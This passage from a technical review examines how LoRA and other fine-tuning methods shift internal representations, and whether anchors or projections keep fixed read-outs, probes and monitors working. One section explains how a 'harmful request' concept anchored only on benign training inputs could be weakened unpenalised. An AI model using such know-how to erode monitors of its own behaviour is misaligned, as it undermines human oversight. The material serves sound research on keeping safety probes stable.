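The read-out is a single number, so an adapter of rank 1 is enough to change it by any linear function of $x$. In the two-dimensional example, training turned $W$ from the identity matrix into a rotation, which requires an addition of rank 2. A rank-1 adapter with $\alpha = 1$, $B = (1, 0)^\top$ and $A = (-0.4, 0.8)$ produces

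$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The read-out falls to 0.6 on the input $(1, 0)$ and rises to 0.8 on $(0, 1)$, exactly as it did after the rotation.

If every column of $B$ is perpendicular to $v$, which requires only $r$ equations, this adapter cannot change the read-out for any $x$. The constraint is a form of exact projection, and SafeLoRA applies a related projection to adapters for chat models. As with freezing, the earlier layers must also stay fixed to preserve the read-out.

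Duan's failed probes showed that representations move under LoRA, and *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measures how far. After seven rounds with one LoRA variant, activations just before the output layer had changed by 97% of their original size on mathematical prompts. Nearly all of this was a change in direction, equivalent to a turn of about 58 degrees if the activations kept their length. The model's loss on mathematical reference text still fell, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the drift.

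Some of the movement in the representation may be easy to correct. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a "shift adapter", which applies the same shift to every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the part of LoRA's shift that was common to all inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the shift adapter's, compared with 0.06 for a random, untrained LoRA. A constant shift changes every score from a linear read-out by the same amount, so recalibrating a monitor's threshold would correct for it.

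*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve. A two-layer network learns one task by ordinary training, then a second through a LoRA adapter on its hidden layer. The first task's output weights stay frozen while the network learns the second, so any new error on the first task comes from drift in the hidden layer.

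LoRA's benefit depended on how far training on the first task had progressed. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning if the hidden units had not yet *specialised*, meaning that each one matched a particular feature of the first task. Once they had specialised, LoRA reused those units and caused just as much forgetting. A designated representation is usually a concept the network has already learned well, so the second case is probably more relevant.

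Higher ranks increased forgetting. The second task had five features, and raising the rank above five added little learning but still increased forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), by contrast, finds nearly the same forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when the tasks use almost perpendicular directions. In those experiments, the adapter's gradients had an effective rank of about 1 whatever the nominal rank, which could explain the difference.

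Choosing where the adapter acts reduced forgetting more than lowering its rank did. Marchetta and colleagues ranked the ten hidden units by the size of their output weights for the first task, froze the top five and let the adapter change only the others. At equal progress on the second task, this greatly reduced forgetting, even after the units had specialised. Freezing random units, or the least important ones, worked much less well. The method also helped a ResNet-18 image network that learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then ten more. Without the method, the share of the LoRA update that fell on the most important channels matched chance at every rank.

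### Intruder dimensions

Several studies have found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, but LoRA sometimes also learns less, which could fully explain why it forgets less. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) controlled for this by training RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks until both methods reached equivalent accuracy. LoRA still forgot less, as measured by the model's loss on a sample of its original training text.

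They then used the singular value decomposition to examine how the weights had changed. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the *singular value*. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely matched those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest were nearly perpendicular to every original direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. A direction can be nearly perpendicular to each original direction even though the original directions together span the whole space. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all the original ones has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

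In a sweep of learning rates on one task, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured as loss on the original training text, and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found across 14 models that LoRA learns best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compares the two at the same rate, which can understate how much LoRA changes the original model's behavior in ordinary use. Even at equal rates, LoRA reduced attention drift in that study but did not eliminate it.

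To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

The damage built up over repeated training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. At every LoRA rank, performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. They retrained the output layer for each task before testing it, so a misaligned output layer cannot explain the loss.

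Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict when intruder dimensions appear. Multiply a finished adapter by a factor $s$, so that $s = 1$ is the adapter as trained. An intruder should appear in a given matrix once $s$ exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

Here $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of $BA$, and $\bar\theta$ depends only on the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_p$ of the original matrix. For a square matrix,

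$$\frac{1}{\bar\theta} = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{z_0}{z_0^2 - \sigma_i^2},$$

with $z_0$ just above the largest $\sigma_i$. Suppose that one of 4,096 singular values is 2 and the rest are 1. With $z_0 = 2.02$, $\bar\theta$ is about 1.5. The adapter's strongest piece can therefore be weaker than the strongest original one and still create an intruder, because the existing weights add to it. If that piece has strength 3, $s^*$ is 0.5 and the adapter as trained is well past the threshold.

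The derivation assumes that the adapter's directions are random relative to the original ones. Real adapters produced intruders somewhat earlier than predicted, but the prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of 9,840 measurements across 18 adapters. The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. In two models, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest was typically below 1% of the threshold.

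Xie and Alanwar used the threshold to limit the adapter's strength in each layer, lowering $\alpha$ wherever the strength would otherwise exceed $0.7\,\bar\theta$ at the end of training. In the example, the limit is 1.05, so $\alpha$ would drop to 35% of its value. They tested the rule on Mistral-7B, the most fragile model in the study, where ordinary rank-256 training had produced intruders in 91% of the layers. The rule reduced forgetting, measured by the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, without hurting performance on the new mathematical task.

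Setting the budget layer by layer contributed little. Lowering $\alpha$ by the same average amount in every layer worked about as well, and halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12. The calculation is useful mainly for determining in advance how strong an update a model tolerates. On Qwen2.5-7B, which was already below its threshold in most layers, the rule correctly changed almost nothing.

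Staying below the threshold doesn't protect a designated representation. Xie and Alanwar found that updates along a matrix's existing top directions created no intruders at any strength. For example, if the read-out $v$ is the strongest output direction of $W_0$, the rank-1 update $-v v^\top W_0$ sets the read-out to zero for every input without adding any new direction.

### Confining the weights and anchoring the concepts

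*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Concept-Guided Retention (CGR), which protects chosen concepts directly by adding two penalties to the training of any adapter. CGR takes its list of concepts from a frozen sparse autoencoder. The main tests read concepts after layer 8 in the image model CLIP and at layer 19 of 32 in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

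Before training starts, CGR runs the new task's inputs through the original network and picks two sets of concepts. The *task set* holds the concepts with the most influence on the new task. CGR estimates this influence by multiplying each concept's activation by the gradient of the task loss with respect to that activation, then summing the products within each input and averaging across inputs. The *retention set* holds the 128 concepts with the highest average activation on the same inputs, excluding those in the task set. These are general-purpose features that the task uses incidentally, so training is likely to disturb them.

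The *confine* penalty discourages the adapter from writing outside the task concepts:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \lVert (I - U U^\top)\, \Delta W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions the autoencoder uses to write the task concepts. The *anchor* penalty compares the retention concepts before and after adaptation:

$$L_{\text{anc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(h_{\text{ft}}(x)) - f(h_0(x)) \rVert^2, \qquad f_j(h) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot h + b_j).$$

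$h_0$ is the original activation, $h_{\text{ft}}$ is the adapted one, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the autoencoder's weights for detecting concept $j$. The frozen base supplies the original values, so the method needs no stored activations and no inputs beyond those of the new task.

The confine penalty alone cannot protect retained concepts, because concepts overlap. Let the only permitted writing direction be $(1, 0)$, and let the detector for a retained concept be $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. An update that moves the activation by $(t, 0)$ satisfies the confine condition for any $t$, but it changes the detector's reading by $0.6t$ while the concept stays active. At $t = 5$, a reading of 2 rises to 5.

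Kowsar and colleagues prove a general version. Let $W_{\text{ret}}$ hold the detectors for the retained concepts, and let $W_J$ hold some of them, all active both before and after the update on a set of inputs $S$. The drift in the concepts then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}_S(x)\, \lVert W_J\, \Delta W x \rVert^2 \big] \;\le\; L_{\text{anc}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert W_{\text{ret}}\, \Delta W x \rVert^2 ,$$

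where $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ is 1 for inputs in $S$ and 0 for all others. The upper limit holds because $\max(0, \cdot)$ never enlarges a difference. The lower limit holds because an active detector is linear. As long as the detectors overlap with the permitted directions, the lower limit can grow with the square of the update, even when the update never leaves those directions. A limit on where the weights move is therefore not a limit on how far the concepts move.

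The proof assumes that only the last layer before the read-out is adapted, so that $x$ stays fixed. The experiments also included adapters in earlier layers, where the two limits don't apply exactly. This doesn't weaken the argument against relying on weights alone, since earlier adapters only give the concepts more ways to move. The anchor penalty doesn't need the assumption because it measures the activations directly.

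The tests on CLIP show how the penalties combine. Each row of the table lists what was added to a LoRA adapter, which then learned to recognise either aircraft or birds. Retention is the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 without any training on that dataset. The original model scored 78.2%.

| Added to LoRA | Aircraft accuracy | Retention after aircraft | Retention after birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 53.1% | 59.5% |
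| Hard projection onto task concepts | 57.5% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| Hard projection and anchor | 58.4% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Confine penalty | 59.8% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Anchor penalty | 59.2% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| Both penalties | 60.1% | 72.0% | 73.2% |

Forcing the whole update into the task concepts worsened both new-task performance and retention compared with no constraint. The two-dimensional example suggests this happens because an adapter that can write in only a few directions has to move further along them to learn the task, which disturbs every retained concept that overlaps with them. The soft version lets the adapter use other directions when they help enough.

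Averaged over ten image tasks and four retention tests, retention was 82.6% before training, 74.1% after training with plain LoRA, and 80.2% after training with CGR, so CGR prevented about 70% of the loss. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on instructions, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 61.5% to 27.6% with plain LoRA but only to 43.5% with CGR, which prevented just under half of the loss. Its score for following instructions rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.2 out of 10. Plain LoRA raised the scores on two other tests of factual knowledge, so those tests don't help to judge CGR.

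LoRA-Null, a simpler method, came close on images, keeping 79.6% without CGR. It starts the adapter in directions that a sample of earlier inputs doesn't use. On Llama it kept 47.0% of trivia, more than LoRA with CGR, but its instruction score was only 3.5. Adding CGR to LoRA-Null raised retention to 81.7% on images and 55.9% on trivia, though the instruction score stayed low.

On most image tasks, CGR reduced accuracy little or not at all, and it often improved it, perhaps because eight of the ten tasks had only 1,000 training examples and the penalties limited overfitting. The clearest drop was on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.8%. Accuracy also fell by 0.7 points on a task about the orientation of synthetic shapes. Kowsar and colleagues point out that neither task involves classifying natural objects. Keeping the network's general features fixed may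 reduce accuracy more on tasks that need those features to be reused in a new way.

Anchoring more concepts didn't help. Including the task concepts in the anchor reduced accuracy on the new task, with or without the confine penalty. Anchoring every concept outside the task set left accuracy on aircraft almost unchanged, but retention was 66.4%, compared with 69.2% for 128 random concepts and 72.0% for the selected 128. On Llama, retention on TriviaQA was 43.4% with random concepts and 43.5% with selected ones, so the evidence for careful selection comes mostly from the image model.

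CLIP does rely on the selected concepts. Setting them to zero lowered retention by about ten percentage points, while removing an equal number of random active concepts lowered it hardly at all. CGR reduces the drift of the selected concepts but doesn't stop it. In the aircraft experiment, a measure of how strongly the adapter wrote to the retention concepts fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

Someone who wants to protect a particular concept could add it to the retention set, but the anchor would protect the concept only on training inputs that contain it. Suppose the concept is "harmful request" and the new task contains none. Its detector then outputs zero on every training input, before and after training, so the anchor can detect only false alarms. The adapter could weaken the response to real harmful requests without any penalty. Results on CLIP are consistent with this. Anchoring the 128 least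 active concepts gave 64.8% retention after the aircraft task, slightly less than the confine penalty alone. Such a concept would need its own reference inputs.

### Editing activations instead of weights

LoRA changes activations by changing weights. *Representation fine-tuning* instead leaves all the weights frozen and learns a small edit to the activations as they pass through. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, apply it to a sequence of image tasks in a method called CoRe. For an activation $e$ with $d$ numbers, the edit is

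$$e' = e + R^\top (W e + b - R e),$$

where $R$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. If the rows of $R$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the edit replaces the $r$ coordinates $Re$ with the learned values $We + b$ and leaves the rest of $e$ unchanged. A read-out $v$ at that point is therefore exactly safe if $Rv = 0$, whatever the other parameters do. With $R = (0, 1)$, for example, no edit can change the first coordinate. But the rest of the network processes the edited activation, so a read-out at a later layer can still move.

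CoRe doesn't use this property to protect a chosen direction. Its stated safeguard is that the edit is never larger than $\lVert We + b - Re \rVert$ when the rows of $R$ meet the condition above. Training can make $W$ and $b$ larger whenever that improves task performance, so this bound doesn't put a fixed limit on drift. The paper gives the condition as $R^\top R = I$, which is impossible when $r < d$. The bound follows from $R R^\top = I$ instead.

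CoRe's results are good but uneven. In a test where a vision transformer learned CIFAR classes in batches, final accuracy was 86.0% with CoRe, 85.2% with a conventional adapter and 81.3% with full fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, CoRe scored 49.1% and full fine-tuning 50.8%. On a benchmark of objects filmed in changing conditions, CoRe scored 59.9% and the plain pretrained model 61.5%. These figures, too, measure only classification accuracy.

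### What an adapter can learn

An adapter improves on freezing only if it can learn enough, so its capacity matters. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models using LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, choosing the best learning rate for each. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided the adapters covered all the layers. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters learned more slowly once they reached their capacity.

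The number of weights in an adapter roughly limits how much it can learn. Earlier work cited by Thinking Machines found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion weights, enough to memorise about 1.4 billion tokens, while pretraining uses tens of trillions. Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorising, so the limit is not sharp, but an adapter of this size could not learn nearly as much as a second pretraining run would teach. For smaller amounts of new text, LoRA can be enough. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), low ranks fell slightly short of full training when a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model learned about recent events, and higher ranks matched or slightly exceeded it.

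Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, because a whole attempt at a problem may yield only one bit, right or wrong. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the same Llama model has 3 million weights, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. Larger runs on harder problems gave the same result, and the models developed behaviors such as checking their own work. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports similar findings for training on human preferences. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, so a low rank is compatible with at least some large gains in capability.

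Reinforcement learning may also change a model's representations less than supervised fine-tuning does, according to studies cited in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). But even a rank-1 adapter can overwrite a read-out, so an adapter's small size doesn't protect the representation by itself.

LoRA did poorly at multi-step procedures in Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues' *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026). They trained models on conversations that followed a flowchart, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim, and had another model grade the results from 1 to 5. On travel booking, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for completing the task correctly, while LoRA scored 2.54 at rank 32 and 2.10 at rank 128. On insurance claims, which had 55 steps, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA scored 2.10 at rank 128. The gap was small on technical support (4.50 against 4.14). The adapted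 models nearly always ended the conversation, but they skipped decisions or left out required information.

Thinking Machines might have missed a failure like this in its supervised tests because it compared methods by loss. In the travel experiment, the LoRA model had a lower loss on unseen conversations than the fully fine-tuned model (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure less well.

Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to the high rank of the updates that full fine-tuning learned. These updates had an average effective rank of 761 to 1,026, and the best rank-128 approximation captured only 43% to 51% of their squared size. LoRA therefore cannot copy those updates, but a different low-rank solution could still exist. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, full fine-tuning also spread its updates over hundreds of directions, yet LoRA performed the task equally well. Dennis and colleagues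 also tried only one learning rate for LoRA, so better settings might close some of the gap.

Merging each finished adapter into the weights and starting another gets around the capacity limit. Thirty-two successive adapters of rank 128 could together change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in every direction. But after the first merge the base is no longer the original network, and this procedure made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning in Shuttleworth and colleagues' sequence of six tasks. The adapters can instead be kept separate, but then each one has to learn its task without the others. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning over a sequence of tasks, but full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

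Kowsar and colleagues' language experiment, the most relevant one for protecting a chosen representation, was short by comparison. It trained Llama-3.1-8B for 780 steps of 128 examples each, at most 51 million tokens in total. The model learned to follow instructions, which mostly draws on abilities the base model already has. Nobody has yet tested the anchor penalty in a long reinforcement-learning run of the kind in which LoRA matches full fine-tuning.

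## Anchoring activations: the ResNet-18 experiment and its cost to later learning

Developers can also apply an anchor penalty without an adapter, while every weight in the network trains. The weights can then change in any way that keeps the activations on the reference inputs near their recorded values. It is unclear how much new learning this rules out. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested this in an image network that learned 20 tasks in a row.

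### Twenty tasks and one fixed set of images

Si and Qin wanted to know why neurons keep changing their responses to familiar things while memories survive. They used artificial networks to test whether the method that prevents forgetting also determines how much the representations drift. They took 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and split them into 20 tasks of five classes each. A ResNet-18, an image network with four successive stages of layers, started from random weights and learned the tasks in order. After each task, the researchers ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network and recorded the activations. They did this for ten networks per training method.

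The researchers compared four methods. Naive training uses only the current task's images. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Learning without Forgetting* copies the network before each task, then trains the network to match the copy's outputs on the new task's images, so it needs no old data. For replay, they stored 300 images per class.

With naive training, the network learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation kept the activations nearly unchanged, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting came between these extremes. Replay preserved the old tasks best while the network kept learning new ones. But the activations on the first task's images still changed steadily with each new task, and they changed faster in the network's later stages than in its earlier ones.

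Much of this drift under replay preserved the relations between images. In stages 2 to 4, centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, was 0.87 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints and 0.68 to 0.80 between the first and the last. The individual activation vectors changed much more. The network's own classifier could adapt to these changes because it kept training, but a frozen probe could not have.

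Replay gave a similar result in a recurrent network that learned 18 simulated cognitive tasks, such as pointing toward a stimulus or away from it. Accuracy on old tasks almost always stayed at 95% or higher, but the correlation between the network's activity on the same trials at two checkpoints fell to 0.59 for the checkpoints furthest apart.

These comparisons don't show that a network must drift to learn. Si and Qin did not match the methods on how well the network kept old tasks, how well it learned new ones or how far its weights moved. They also ran elastic weight consolidation at a single, very high strength and added a separate penalty for every past task, so the network learned the last task under 19 penalties. They treat it as an example of a nearly frozen network, not as a fair competitor.

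### What the anchor cost

To isolate the effect of drift, Si and Qin kept replay as the training method and varied only how firmly they held the old representation. After the first task, they recorded the activations $h_\ell^*(x)$ of the fixed images $x$ at stages 3 and 4. On later tasks they minimised

$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_a\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell}\left[ \frac{\lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^*(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x'} \lVert h_\ell^*(x') \rVert^2} \right],$$

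where $\ell$ is the stage and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the anchor. Dividing by the average squared size of the old activations keeps a stage with large activations from dominating the penalty.

As the anchor strength $\lambda_a$ increased, the representation drifted less and accuracy on the first task stayed the same. But accuracy on new tasks fell, measured as the best validation accuracy on each task while the network was learning it. Si and Qin plot these results without giving numbers, so the experiment is better evidence that the anchor hinders new learning than of how much it does so.

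Replay already preserved accuracy on the first task without the anchor, so the anchor's benefit was to keep the activations stable. That stability matters only if something outside the training loop uses the activations.

Two features of the experiment probably made anchoring interfere so much with later learning. First, the anchor covered the complete output of both stages, which in a standard ResNet-18 at this image size is $14 \times 14 \times 256 = 50{,}176$ numbers for stage 3 and $7 \times 7 \times 512 = 25{,}088$ for stage 4. That is about 75,000 numbers per image, while the classifier needs only five scores for the first task. Second, the anchored representation came from a network that had seen just five classes, so the network had to learn the other 95 while keeping features that might suit them badly. Anchoring one well-learned concept in a large pretrained model would be a much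 milder constraint.

Si and Qin acknowledge that a different anchor might suppress drift with less harm to later learning, and that their penalty may block useful changes for reasons unrelated to drift. All their networks learned the tasks in the same order. Si and Qin also gave each network the task label for every test image, so it only had to choose among five classes. Drift might differ in a network that has to choose among all the classes it has learned.

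### Anchoring features that are already good

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues anchored a model that had much less left to learn. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image and text model pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures, with a penalty called LDIFS. Like Si and Qin's anchor, LDIFS penalises the squared distance between old and new activations. But it compares the current model's activations with the original model's on the new task's training images, so it needs no stored data from earlier tasks. It combines activations from several depths because anchoring only the last layer worked much less well.

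Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of ten datasets. To check what each copy had lost, they trained new linear classifiers on its features for other datasets. The table compares LDIFS with ordinary fine-tuning and with a penalty on the distance the weights move. For each method, the researchers trained the new output layer first and then the whole image encoder. The last row averages all ten runs.

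| Fine-tuned on | Measure | Ordinary | Weight penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Accuracy on this task | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| | Change on other datasets, in points | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Traffic signs | Accuracy on this task | 98.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| | Change on other datasets, in points | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet | Accuracy on this task | 82.1% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
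| | Change on other datasets, in points | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Average of ten | Accuracy on this task | 91.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| | Change on other datasets, in points | −2.6 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

On average, LDIFS prevented the loss on other datasets without lowering accuracy on the new task. Penalising distance in weights instead lowered new-task accuracy by about one point, probably because that distance is a poor proxy for distance in activations.

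The contrast with the ResNet-18 comes partly from differences between the experiments. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the penalty strength that performed best on held-out data from the new task, which favours settings that don't interfere with learning. Si and Qin deliberately raised the strength until learning suffered. CLIP's features also already suited most of the new tasks, so they didn't have to change much for the model to perform well.

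When a model trained on satellite photographs with LDIFS, the penalty applied only to those photographs, but the model's features for ordinary objects and traffic signs also stayed close to the originals. A broad anchor might therefore give a chosen representation some protection even when the reference inputs don't contain the concept. The test is indirect, though, because it used newly trained classifiers rather than fixed ones.

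Mukhoti and colleagues also trained CLIP on three sequences of three tasks. In one, the model learned house numbers, then ten classes of everyday objects, then aerial scenes. Accuracy on house numbers fell 6.5 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 4.5 with the weight penalty and 0.4 with LDIFS. LDIFS also gave the highest accuracy of the three methods on the final task, at 95.0%. This sequence is short compared with Si and Qin's 20 tasks, but the result shows that an anchor doesn't always make the next task harder to learn.

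### Holding distances instead of positions

Wang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Preserving for Continual Multitask Learning*, loosen the anchor by letting the activations move together as long as the distances between them stay the same. They study networks that learn new labels for the same kind of input, such as one facial attribute after another. If $z_i$ is the old activation for input $i$ and $z_i'$ is the new one, the penalty over a batch of $N$ inputs is

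$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} m_{ij} \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 - \lVert z_i' - z_j' \rVert^2 \Big)^2 .$$

The factor $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the two inputs have the same label in the new task and 0 otherwise, so the penalty doesn't apply to pairs that the new task needs to separate. A frozen copy of the previous network supplies the old distances, and the method also trains the network to reproduce that copy's outputs for earlier tasks, without storing any old examples.

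This penalty allows much of the drift that Si and Qin's anchor prevents. In the two-dimensional example, the rotation keeps the squared distance between the activations for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ at 2, so the penalty is zero, but the fixed read-out's output still falls from 1 to 0.6. The method therefore suits a system that can refit its read-outs after every update, but it doesn't suit a monitor or value function that has to stay the same.

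Ignoring pairs with different labels can harm even a refitted linear read-out. Suppose a concept originally moves every activation one unit to the right. For all inputs with one of the new labels, training could change this to one unit to the left. Distances within each label group would stay the same, but no single linear read-out could detect the concept in both groups. Training on the previous network's answers makes this less likely for concepts that an earlier task used, but does little to protect others.

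The method achieved good accuracy. On ten facial attributes learned in sequence, it averaged 73.5%, compared with 71.7% for the best other continual-learning method and 72.2% for separate networks trained on one attribute each. With a larger network and higher-resolution images, it reached 85.1%, compared with 70.9% for the next best. The reported standard deviations were often several percentage points, so the smaller differences are less certain. In one test on driving scenes, where the weather, setting and time of day all changed between tasks, the method scored 74.0%, below the 76.0% of unprotected fine-tuning.

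On movement-sensor recordings of physical exercises, the network scored 86.0% when the penalty held all the distances and 88.2% when it held only those within a label. This agrees with Si and Qin's finding that a stricter anchor leaves less room for learning, though the difference is small next to the standard deviations of about 12 points.

### Holding outputs and measuring the drift underneath

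Learning without Forgetting constrains only a network's answers, and in the ResNet-18 it allowed moderate drift. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, applied the same idea to language models under the name *self-distillation*. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy. They then taught the model 8,000 facts it didn't know, mixed with 8,000 it did, using a loss that penalized differences between its next-token probabilities and the copy's. They tested it on other facts it had known beforehand.

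| Method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, stronger | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on the old facts had peaked at about 93%. It fell by around 2 points with self-distillation and around 15 with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation reduced accuracy on the new facts by only 1.2 points. When elastic weight consolidation was made strong enough to protect the old facts almost as well, it cut new learning by more than half.

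To see what happened inside the model, Kaplan and colleagues taught it which countries 10,000 invented places were in. Some names, such as "Bergadena", combined pieces of real place names, while others were random identifiers. The researchers measured drift at layer 14 as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new activations for real entities that the model had not trained on. Drift rose to about 5% during the first pass over the data in every condition. It then rose to about 11% with ordinary fine-tuning on the realistic names, but stayed near 5% with self-distillation on the same names and with ordinary fine-tuning on random identifiers. If every activation turned by the same angle, 11% drift would correspond to about 27 degrees and 5% to about 18 degrees.

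The comparison with random identifiers suggests why the extra drift occurs. Kaplan and colleagues model the network as a memory in which each subject has an activation vector $k$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. A small training step on a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\, \big( u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u) \big)\, \big( k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}} \big),$$

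where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The researchers tested four kinds of invented name whose average similarity to real cities ranged from 0.45 to 0.71. Forgetting increased from 2.1 to 10.3 points in the same order.

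By this account, protection should hinder later learning very little when the new material is unlike the designated concept, because ordinary training then barely disturbs the concept. The difficult case is new material that resembles the concept without being an instance of it. In this experiment, holding the outputs reduced the interference, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

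Stronger self-distillation preserved more old facts but made new ones slower to learn. When the frozen copy was the original model, which had not yet learned the question format, new facts took longer to learn and accuracy on old ones was lower than with any later copy, because such an early anchor holds the network to behaviour that it needs to change.

Self-distillation constrains only the network's outputs, so it does not guarantee that a chosen internal representation will be preserved. Kaplan and colleagues did not test a fixed probe, and even the remaining 5% could matter if it lay along the probe's direction.

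### Holding only what the read-out uses

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, analyse which activation changes a read-out can detect. Let the read-out multiply the activation $h$ by a matrix $R$, with one row for each output. The rows of $R$ span a subspace called the *read-out range*. Every direction perpendicular to it belongs to the *null space*. Any change in the activation splits into two parts,

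$$\Delta h = C C^\top \Delta h + N N^\top \Delta h,$$

where the columns of $C$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the range, and those of $N$ do the same for the null space. Since $RN = 0$, the second part has no effect on the read-out. For a single probe, the range is one direction, so in a residual stream of width 4,096 the other 4,095 dimensions are free.

The two-dimensional example shows how much new-task learning this could preserve. The activation starts at $h^* = (1, 0)$, the read-out is the first coordinate, and the new task would move the activation to $t = (0.6, -0.8)$. The new-task loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - t \rVert^2$, which starts at 0.4. A full anchor adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h - h^* \rVert^2$, and with $\lambda = 9$ the activation moves a tenth of the way, to $(0.96, -0.08)$. An anchor on the read-out alone adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(h_1 - 1)^2$, and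 with the same $\lambda$ the activation settles at $(0.96, -0.8)$. The read-out is 0.96 in both cases, but the remaining new-task loss is 0.324 with the full anchor and 0.065 with the read-out anchor.

Existing methods restrict the null space more than necessary. Anthes and colleagues trained a small image network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then on ten further tasks. The layer before the output had 128 units, so the first task's read-out used at most ten dimensions and left at least 118 free, which made up the null space. When they made elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence or Learning without Forgetting strong enough to preserve the first task well, activations moved less in both the used and the free dimensions, and the network learned the last task less well. With replay, activations kept moving in both, and the network stayed accurate on the first task without learning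 the last one any worse.

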